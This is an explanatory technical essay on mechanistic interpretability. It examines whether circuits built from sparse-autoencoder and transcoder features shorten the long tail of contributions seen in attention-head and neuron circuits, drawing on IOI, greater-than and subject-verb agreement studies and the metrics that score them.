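# Do feature circuits shorten the long tail left by attention-head and neuron circuits?

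## What the tail of a circuit is and what a change of basis can do to it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers who apply it to language models often look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and the connections among them that they propose as the cause of one behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. A few parts usually account for much of the behaviour, and a long tail of small contributions accounts for the rest. Since 2024 several groups have built circuits from learned units called features instead of the model's own parts, because they wanted circuits that people could understand. Whether this also shortened the tail is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on simple arithmetic about what a change of units can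 do.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, on its way up the stack, is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

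$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ comes from attention and $m^{(i)}$ from the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention consists of several heads, and each head brings information from other token positions to the current one, for instance the fact that the subject was plural. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and then multiplies by a matrix, the down-projection, to get back to the original length. An attention head or a whole MLP block is a component.

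Strictly, a neuron is one number in that longer list, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, but some papers use the word more broadly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, so its neurons include coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. "Output coordinate" is a safer name for those. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons; Arora and colleagues describe such a basis as privileged. The down-projection then mixes the neurons together, and no comparable pressure singles out the coordinates of the result. A comparison between features and "neurons" can give quite different results depending on which kind it counts.

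### Circuits and how researchers score them

To find a circuit, researchers draw the model as a graph and keep part of it, and the part they keep is the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Counted this way, even GPT-2 small, a modest model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

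Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means overwriting a node's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The replacement can be zero, the node's average over a dataset, or its value on a corrupted input. For "The keys on the cabinet", Hanna and colleagues would run the model on "The key on the cabinet" and copy activations from that run. Zero is the riskiest choice because it can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the model may then fail even if the ablated node was unimportant.

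Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Write $m(C)$ for the average score on the task when only circuit $C$ is left intact, $m(M)$ for the score of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ for the score with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues then define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

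A circuit that does everything the model does scores 1. The score can exceed 1 because some nodes work against the behaviour, and a circuit that leaves them out can do better than the model. Hanna and colleagues select parts by the absolute size of their scores, because picking only the helpful ones would give a stronger circuit but a less accurate picture of the model.

The complement test instead ablates the circuit, keeps everything else, and computes the same ratio, which should now be close to 0. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both call this completeness, a word with at least two other meanings in the same literature. The test is informative about missing backups. If a model has two separate routes to the right verb and either suffices, a circuit made of one route gets a perfect 1 for faithfulness, but its complement also scores 1. The test is much less informative about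 the tail. If ten nodes form a chain and removing any one of them stops the behaviour, a circuit containing just one of those nodes passes the test, even though a working circuit needs all ten.

### The tail as a curve

The tail appears when one plots faithfulness against the number of nodes kept. Researchers score every node, rank the nodes by size of score, keep the top $k$, ablate the rest, and repeat for larger and larger $k$. The score is usually an attribution, an estimate from the model's gradients of how much one node contributes to the output. (Ablating each node in turn would be more direct, but it takes a separate run of the model for every node.)

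How long a circuit's tail looks depends on how much of the total effect the circuit must recover. Suppose 1,000 nodes have contributions that simply add up, and the $k$-th largest is proportional to $1/k$. The top 24 nodes then supply 50% of the total, but reaching 90% takes 473. The same model would seem to have a tidy circuit at the first threshold and an unreadable one at the second. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance, which is a reasonable target but doesn't show how many more edges it would take to recover the rest.

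*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a curve of this kind for one prompt, where a model completes an acronym. The nodes are mostly features from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features can write to several layers, and the measure is a score computed on the graph rather than faithfulness under ablation. The curve still has the familiar shape. Keeping 27 nodes gives a score of 0.58, 55 nodes 0.70, 137 nodes 0.83 and 236 nodes 0.87, so the first 27 nodes add twice as much to the score as the next 209 combined.

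The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as one node. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Marks and colleagues do the same for sentences built from a template, but for free text they sum a feature's effects over positions and count it once. This choice can change the count by a factor of ten. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in an image-generating model and found a median of 10,356 nodes per graph for features in the model's image stream. Merging the copies of each feature across positions reduced this to about 900 to 1,000 without any change of basis.

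### Why learned features might help

A basis is a set of directions for writing a vector as a sum. A layer's neurons already provide one. The main reason to look for another is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data when each feature was rarely active. In superposition, the features' directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. This interference is rare because the features are rarely active, and a nonlinearity can filter much of it out.

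*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a model with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Neurons have to respond to several unrelated things, and the model must "smear" its concepts across many neurons, as Ameisen and colleagues put it. A circuit that uses one smeared concept has to include every neuron that carries part of it. On this account, much of the tail is an artefact of the units, and the tail would be much shorter if the circuit were described with the true feature directions.

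That is an expectation and may be wrong for a given model or task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Neurons that respond to several things don't prove that superposition is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same mixed neurons can appear without it, when features at right angles to each other, with room for all of them, are rotated away from the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons map cleanly to features, though this seems rare in large language models. Where one neuron already represents a concept, another basis can only match that or make it worse.

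A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a new set of directions from a model's activations, without labels. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Each $v_i$ is a learned direction of length one, $f_i$ is the amount of it present in $x$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the other terms don't reproduce. From here on, a feature is one of these learned units. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs to keep both $\varepsilon$ and the sum of the $f_i$ small. Keeping the sum small drives most $f_i$ to zero on any one input. A newer kind, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest. The list of directions, called the dictionary, is long. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. These SAEs have 32,768 features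 and use 16 at a time.

Like an SAE, a transcoder has a wide hidden layer in which few units are active, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. Its features therefore replace the block's neurons, which makes it much easier to follow a computation from one layer to another. Each transcoder feature has one set of input weights and one set of output weights, whereas tracing an SAE feature through the block involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

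Neither kind of dictionary is exact. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1–15% of the variance of $x$. They keep it in the graph as an error node, which holds whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. Features and errors then add up to the original activation, and the model runs exactly as before. An error node counts as one node, but it has as many coordinates as $x$ and comes with no interpretation of them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such a node with a single neuron is unfair. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an error node also has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a cause back past it. What reconstruction error contains is a separate research question.

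### The accounting identity

Take one site, meaning one activation vector at one place in the model and one token position. Let $x$ be its value on the real input and $x'$ the value that an ablation would write in. Let $m$ be the measured behaviour, for example the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to $x$. To first order, the site's contribution to the behaviour is $g \cdot (x - x')$. (Marks and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.)

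Written out in coordinates, this is

$$g \cdot (x - x') = \sum_j g_j\,(x_j - x'_j),$$

and each term is the attribution of one coordinate. Now substitute the SAE's decomposition for both $x$ and $x'$. The constant $b$ cancels, and

$$g \cdot (x - x') = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)(f_i - f'_i) \;+\; g \cdot (\varepsilon - \varepsilon').$$

The terms of the sum are the attributions of the features, because by the chain rule the gradient of $m$ with respect to $f_i$ is $g \cdot v_i$. The last term is the attribution of the error node.

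So the two totals are equal however good the dictionary is, even if its directions are random. A new basis can move a site's contribution into few nodes, many nodes, or the error, but it cannot remove any of it.

The argument also applies to neurons and transcoders. An MLP block's output is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its column of the down-projection, plus a constant. It is also a sum over transcoder features, plus a constant and an error. Neurons, output coordinates, SAE features of the MLP output and transcoder features therefore all divide the same first-order total for that block. If one of them gives a shorter circuit, the difference comes entirely from how unevenly it divides that total and how much it leaves to the error node.

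### Eight neurons or one feature

Suppose one concept occupies a single direction that spreads evenly over eight neurons. Each neuron contributes 1/8 of the behaviour. Four neurons account for 50% of it and seven for 87.5%, so reaching 90% takes all eight.

If a trained dictionary finds the direction but captures only 70% of its strength, the new description has one feature that contributes 0.7 and one error node that contributes 0.3. The feature alone is enough to reach 50%, an obvious improvement. Reaching 90% takes both nodes, which is still far fewer than eight, but one of them is the error node. Without it, the total stops at 70%, however many other features the dictionary holds.

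The usual quality measure for dictionaries would not raise much alarm here. That measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, is quadratic. An error of 0.3 times the activation leaves $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the variance unexplained, which is well inside the range that Marks and colleagues reported for their SAEs. The same error carries 30% of the behaviour. (In general the link can go either way, since an error that points in a direction irrelevant to the behaviour costs nothing.)

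One extreme is an empty dictionary, which has no features. Then $x = b + \varepsilon$, and the circuit is a single error node, which is the best possible result by node count but explains nothing. The other extreme is a dictionary whose directions are the neuron axes. It has no error, and its features are the eight neurons.

### Where the identity stops holding

The identity applies to one site at a time. A feature in the residual stream at layer 3 acts partly through the residual stream at layer 4, so adding attributions over both layers counts that influence twice. The total also differs between sites, because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far at that position, and an MLP output carries only what one block adds to it. A residual-stream circuit and an MLP circuit of equal size therefore don't account for the same total.

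Some methods restore a kind of conservation across layers by freezing the nonlinear parts of the model. Arora and colleagues use RelP, an attribution method that treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. They prove that total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's input (before its threshold) is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and Mazur and colleagues have a matching result for their graphs before any pruning. These results are exact for a frozen copy of the model, but the real model can respond differently.

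A gradient describes small changes, so it can mispredict the effect of the large ones that ablation makes. In the simplest failure, described by Hanna and colleagues, the behaviour is flat around $x$, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero even when overwriting the node would change the output a great deal. Marks and colleagues found that attributions underestimated true effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream of Pythia-70M, and switched to integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between $x'$ and $x$. The identity still holds with this average in place of $g$, provided all the nodes at a site move together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an intervention can shift attention patterns, nonlinear gates and normalisation, and recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by ablation.

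Li measured a similar shift in the SAE dictionaries. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. A graph computed beforehand still uses the old selection. On the main Pythia-70M pair, its predictions of the next layer's feature activations had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change scores 1. Li's corrected graph adds the predicted changes and then selects features again, which reduced the error to 0.121. However, the corrected graph was worse than the uncorrected one at predicting the model's output on subject–verb agreement. Li tested this on only one task and one pair of SAEs.

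Taking absolute values also breaks the identity. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence in a graph by replacing edge weights with their absolute values and rescaling them, so contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel. A dictionary can produce many such pairs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct a single direction with zero error, using features that lean away from it on opposite sides so that their sideways parts cancel. Suppose the example above had two features, at 1.2 and −0.5, instead of one at 0.7. The signed total would be the same and the error node would still contribute 0.3, but the absolute values would add up to 2.0. The error's share would drop from 30% to 15% without the dictionary capturing anything more.

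### Two numbers for a tail

Two numbers describe a tail reasonably well. The node count at a threshold is the smallest number of top-ranked nodes needed to reach a given share of the behaviour, such as 50% or 90%. The ceiling without error nodes is the largest share that features can recover when all error nodes are removed. The values for the eight-neuron example are below, where the node count can include the error node.

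| Description | Nodes for 50% | Nodes for 90% | Ceiling without error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neurons | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| One feature and an error node | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Empty dictionary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finding the ceiling in a real model requires ablation. The ceiling can be much lower than the loss at any single site would suggest, because losses compound. If a signal passed through six residual-stream dictionaries in a row and each preserved 90% of it, only 53% would remain. Errors in attention and MLP outputs should do less harm, since the residual stream carries the rest of the signal past them. Marks and colleagues found that removing residual-stream errors did more damage than removing attention and MLP errors.

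The node count is not enough on its own, because a worse dictionary can lower it. A dictionary that captured only 5% of the direction would have a ceiling of 0.05, yet it would reach 90% with a single node, the error node, while the better dictionary needs two.

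## How long the tail is when the parts are attention heads and MLP blocks

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured GPT-2 small's performance on this task by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

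### The 2022 circuit

Their circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. Three name mover heads there copy whichever name they attend to, and the information steers their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". Other heads play supporting roles, and two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the remaining attention heads with their averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people, the circuit still produced 87% of the logit difference.

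The count leaves out the MLP blocks, which kept running throughout, so the circuit may not be as short, or the remainder as modest, as they look. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those later blocks destroyed the behaviour. Either the blocks make many small contributions or they can stand in for one another. In both cases, the 26 heads relied on the MLP blocks.

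### Edge counts from 70% to 95%

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counted MLP blocks as well as heads, using a graph with 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges. Elimadi tested whether adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its error, leads to smaller circuits. One copy of GPT-2 small was trained further on ordinary text (the standard model), and other copies on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed text. To find a circuit, Elimadi scored every edge with the integrated-gradients method of Hanna and colleagues, kept the top $k$ edges, and replaced the values of the rest with those from a prompt with the two names swapped.

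The table gives the first circuit size that reached each level of faithfulness. It includes a second task, greater-than, in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. (The greater-than counts follow from the paper's raw faithfulness values.)

| Task and model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
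| IOI, adversarially trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Greater-than, standard | 128 | 128 | 128 | 256 | 8,000 |
| Greater-than, adversarially trained | 128 | 128 | 128 | 256 | 2,000 |

For the standard model on IOI, 1,000 edges (3% of the graph) give a faithfulness of 0.87. The curve is then nearly flat, reaching 0.89 at 2,000 edges, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.91 at 8,000, before it climbs to 0.98 at 16,000, about half the graph. On average, an edge added between 512 and 1,000 raises faithfulness roughly fifty times as much as one added between 1,000 and 8,000. Hanna and colleagues' 85% target falls just before the flat stretch, so a circuit can meet it and still lack nearly all of the tail.

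Because the curve is flat, the counts also depend heavily on the threshold. Moving it from 87% to 91% raises the count from 1,000 to 8,000. Elimadi tried only sixteen sizes, so the 90% crossing lies between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the 95% crossing between 8,000 and 16,000. Elimadi did one run per model, on 200 prompts, and reported no error bars. A second standard model, trained further on a different corpus, reached 95% at 8,000 edges. The counts may also be too high, since picking edges greedily to keep the circuit connected gave better curves overall than taking the top $k$. It seems safe to say that going from 85% to 95% takes several times as many edges as reaching 85% did, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

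Greater-than's score rises faster at first, but its tail is even longer relative to its core. The standard model reaches 0.88 with 128 edges, 0.4% of the graph, then needs about sixty times as many to reach 95%. The score also falls from 0.94 at 2,000 edges to 0.87 at 4,000. Some edges in the tail therefore work against the behaviour, and a circuit can pass 90% and later drop below it again. On IOI, harmful edges appear at the start, and the top 32 edges alone score −1.08, worse than keeping no edges. Elimadi suggests this is probably because ranking by absolute size lets in edges that favour the wrong name.

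The adversarially trained model needs only 2,000 edges to reach 95% on IOI, an eighth of the standard model's count, although both have the same heads and blocks and almost the same accuracy. (The comparison on greater-than is less fair because the adversarially trained model is noticeably worse at that task.) A long tail therefore depends partly on the model, not only on the choice of units. Elimadi also trained SAEs on the residual stream entering one of the later blocks. Covering 90% of the absolute attribution to IOI there took 343 features in the standard model and 276 in the adversarially trained one, a much smaller difference than in edges. The features also had a tail, since 48 of them covered 50% in the standard model. Attribution at one site doesn't measure faithfulness, though, so the 343 features shouldn't be compared with the 4,000 edges.

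### How the test changes the length

Even two scores of 87% on the same task can mean different things. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, so a circuit with no preference between the names scores 0%. Elimadi set 0% at the model's logit difference on the prompt with swapped names, where the model should prefer the wrong name about as strongly as it preferred the right one on the original prompt. On that scale, a circuit with no preference scores about 50%, and a score of 87% corresponds to about 74% of the model's full logit difference.

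Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They retested the 2022 circuit under several procedures. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablations followed the circuit's token positions. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. The circuit also did consistently better when the giver's name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when the recipient's did.

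The order of the arithmetic also changes the result. Let $c(x)$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $m(x)$ the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, and the alternative is to divide first:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c(x)}{m(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The first formula divides the circuit's average score by the model's and gives 89%. The second averages the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, and gives 138%. The second result is higher because the prompt on which the model was nearly undecided counts as much as the other. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher percentages from the second formula on real data. Percentages for single prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands,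 so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on many individual prompts.

The choice of ablation can change which parts a circuit needs. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so overwriting that edge with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Overwriting it with zeros destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the edge. Zero ablation can therefore lengthen a circuit by adding parts unrelated to the contrast between two names.

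Whether a circuit is built from nodes or edges affects its size as well as its score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts a node as all its outgoing edges. It measures the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge circuits scored 0.03, node circuits 0.24 and random edges 0.75. In Gemma 2 2B, edge circuits scored 0.04 and node circuits 0.25. A node circuit that keeps a head for one useful edge also keeps all the head's other outgoing edges, which a count of nodes would not show.

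Ranking circuits by faithfulness can also favor the wrong one when they are the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped some edges in a 963-edge version of the IOI circuit for others. They then compared pairs of the altered circuits on faithfulness (here, how closely the output probabilities matched the model's) and on how often each circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts. The more faithful circuit agreed with the model less often in 6.1% of pairs when the ablation used activations from other prompts, 24.7% when it used averages and 19.5% when it used zeros. Among circuits that automated methods had found for IOI and three other tasks, the rate was 13.2–24.4% even with activations from other prompts.

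Some of this is unsurprising, because a circuit can match the probabilities well and still get a close comparison wrong. The answers also came from ablated runs, so they are not a neutral standard. But Geng and colleagues have evidence that ablation itself contributes. For 96 of 100 such pairs, they found a set of the intact model's signals outside the circuits that, when restored, corrected the ranking on new prompts. A difference of a few points in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is better than another, and on the flat part of the IOI curve a few points change the edge count eightfold.

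### Components that do several jobs

One plausible cause of the long tail is that a head or MLP block does more than one thing. Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead marked where "John" first occurred. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the name and one for its position. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and changing a name probably shifts the output of every block a little. Each shift gives small scores to the edges that leave the block, producing a long tail of thousands of low-scoring edges.

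A finer basis could help by separating the part of a block's output that concerns the names from everything else, so that the circuit keeps only one or two of the block's features. This makes the kept part smaller and easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily lower the node count. Any 50 features belong to at most 50 components, and if all contributions are positive and simply add up, those components contribute at least as much as the features do. Splitting components into features then cannot reduce the number of nodes needed for 90%. The count can fall only if contributions inside a component cancel, or if one feature combines contributions from several components, as a feature in the residual stream or a cross-layer transcoder can.

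### Backup components

The other cause is redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this to attention. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the names and the negative heads attend more, so without it the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less.

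*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The original 0.57 is about 0.07 per backup head, which puts these heads in the tail of the intact model. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone. Scores that treat parts one at a time miss this interaction, so they rank the backups poorly. The integrated-gradients method ranked a backup head above an ordinary one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers raised this to 94%.

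A finer basis does not solve this problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a part that does nothing, and their proof applies whether the part is a head, a neuron or a feature. Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed also leave out the shift in attention that activates the backups. Finding the backups takes a second intervention. When Gong and colleagues added the eight heads that their method ranked highest, the circuit became longer but more complete, and the gap between its response and the model's response to losing the name movers shrank from 0.47 to 0.24.

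Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families partly compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text. Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. This compensation doesn't come from any particular part of the model, so no choice of features can make it a node in a circuit. MLP neurons that normally erase a head's output also contribute, by erasing less once the head is gone. Finer units help here, because only a few neurons matter on any one prompt. But Rushing and Nanda found that these neurons differ between prompts, so a circuit meant to cover a whole dataset would have to include many more of them.

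## Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M: a hundred features against 1,500 neurons

The expectation that features make circuits shorter comes largely from one 2024 experiment. Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. With features, they recovered most of the model's performance using fewer than 100 nodes, but they needed about 1,500 of what they called neurons to recover half. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, still hope that SAE features will give "sparser, cleaner" graphs. But the 2024 comparison is now disputed, because its neurons were output coordinates, which Arora and colleagues reject as a baseline. Its feature circuits also contained error nodes, which would complicate the count whatever the baseline.

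### The sentences and the dictionaries

The data consist of sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", and its counterpart, "The athletes that the managers like", with "do". The noun nearest the verb is plural in both, so the model must track the subject across the relative clause. In three other variants, the verb to be predicted comes right after a bare subject ("The parents"), inside the relative clause ("The athlete that the managers") or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Arora and colleagues, who reused this benchmark, describe 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it.

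Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and three in each of the model's six layers, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each of the 19 SAEs has 32,768 features, 64 for every coordinate of the vector it reconstructs, and adds one error node at every token position.

If the program computes the error as the activation minus its reconstruction, raising a feature changes the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts. The two changes cancel, so every feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error fixed while they compute the features' gradients, which makes the error a separate node with its own score.

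### From scores to a circuit

A node's score is its indirect effect, the change in the behaviour when the node alone takes the value it has on the other sentence. For the pair above, let $m$ be $\log P(\text{do}) - \log P(\text{does})$. With $a$ for the node's activation, "clean" for the original sentence and "patch" for its counterpart, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

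The "do" in this formula is the standard notation for an intervention, and has nothing to do with the verb. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect with integrated gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \Big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $N$ is 10 and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. (The formula in the preprint lacks the factor $1/N$, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

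Averaging gradients can capture an effect that a single gradient misses. Suppose a node's activation is 1 on the original sentence and 0 on its counterpart, and the metric rises by 4 per unit of activation up to 0.45 and is flat above that. Changing the activation from 1 to 0 lowers the metric by 1.8. The gradient at the original sentence is zero, so an estimate from that gradient alone is also zero. Of the ten gradients along the way, five are 4 and five are 0, so averaging them gives an estimate of −2.

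Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. They score edges similarly, but the faithfulness test covers only the nodes. The test replaces each node outside the circuit with its average value at that token position, so the ablated model still has information about the template but not about the particular subject.

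The test also skips the first third of the model and starts at layer 2, counting from 0. This is sensible, since early nodes tend to respond to particular words and there is little reason to expect them to carry over to the held-out sentences, which use different words. But the skipped layers probably also have a long tail of features. A feature for "athletes" has no effect in a sentence about doctors. If it has an effect of 1 in one pair out of 30 and none in the others, its average is 0.03, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude it. A circuit that worked from the first layer for any subject would need many such features.

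### The counts

The preprint's counts for Pythia-70M are averages over the four variants. The 2025 version by Marks and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, using public SAEs from Gemma Scope.

| Model | Nodes in a feature circuit for most of the performance | Neurons (output coordinates) for half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

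Explaining about half of the model's performance takes about 15 times as many neurons as features in the small model and 100 times as many in the larger one. The tail consists of the nodes needed to explain the rest. Marks and colleagues plot the whole curve of performance against number of nodes but do not state how many nodes it takes to reach 90%, so these well-known figures describe the head of the circuit much better than its tail.

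Sparsity alone also explains some of the difference. A residual-stream vector in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, and nearly all of them change at least slightly when the subject does. The residual-stream SAEs average only 54 to 108 active features at a time, and a feature that is inactive on both sentences scores zero. For a single pair, the list of candidates is therefore several times shorter. This is a real advantage of a sparse basis, but a dictionary would have it even if its features had nothing to do with grammar.

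In the complement test, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit, even when they left every error node in place. The error nodes are therefore not enough for the task without the features. To get the same result with neurons, they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B. However, as the earlier chain example showed, we can learn little about the tail from this test.

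The average may hide differences between sentences. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report on an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the analysis for relative clauses in Gemma 2 2B. A circuit of roughly 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83, but the mean dropped to 0.53 on the sentences where the model clearly preferred the right verb, about a third of the total. The circuit worked on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

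The drop doesn't carry over directly to the 2024 result. The project calculated a ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, a method that also raised scores for the IOI circuit, whereas Marks and colleagues averaged first and then divided. The project also chose nodes with a simpler gradient estimate. But the two groups are still a reason for caution, because a circuit that recovers half the performance on average might recover nearly all of it on some sentences and almost none on others.

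### How readable the features are

Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate how interpretable individual features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the output tokens it affected most, and some example texts. The ratings cover only Pythia-70M and include units from a second circuit, which predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

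| | Chosen at random | Agreement circuit | Biography circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons (output coordinates) | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

The gap is large, and features in the circuits scored higher than random ones. But raters saw only the 30 units with the largest effects in each circuit, so the ratings give little idea of how readable the smaller contributors are. The raters, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety. They often described a feature by topic and overlooked its grammatical role, which may have lowered the scores for subject–verb agreement.

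Marks and colleagues also compared equal numbers of features and neurons on the biography task. They trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. They ablated the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to the gender signal. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.3%, close to chance. Ablating 55 neurons chosen for the same purpose raised agreement with profession to only 75.5% and lowered agreement with gender to 73.2%. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating 43 features worked nearly as well, but ablating 43 neurons did not help.

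This is better evidence that features concentrate a signal, because the 55 includes only features and no error nodes. The neurons are again output coordinates, and they were ablated to their averages, while features were ablated to zero. Still, removing an unwanted signal is easier than reproducing a behaviour, because it only requires ablating the main contributors and can leave the long tail intact.

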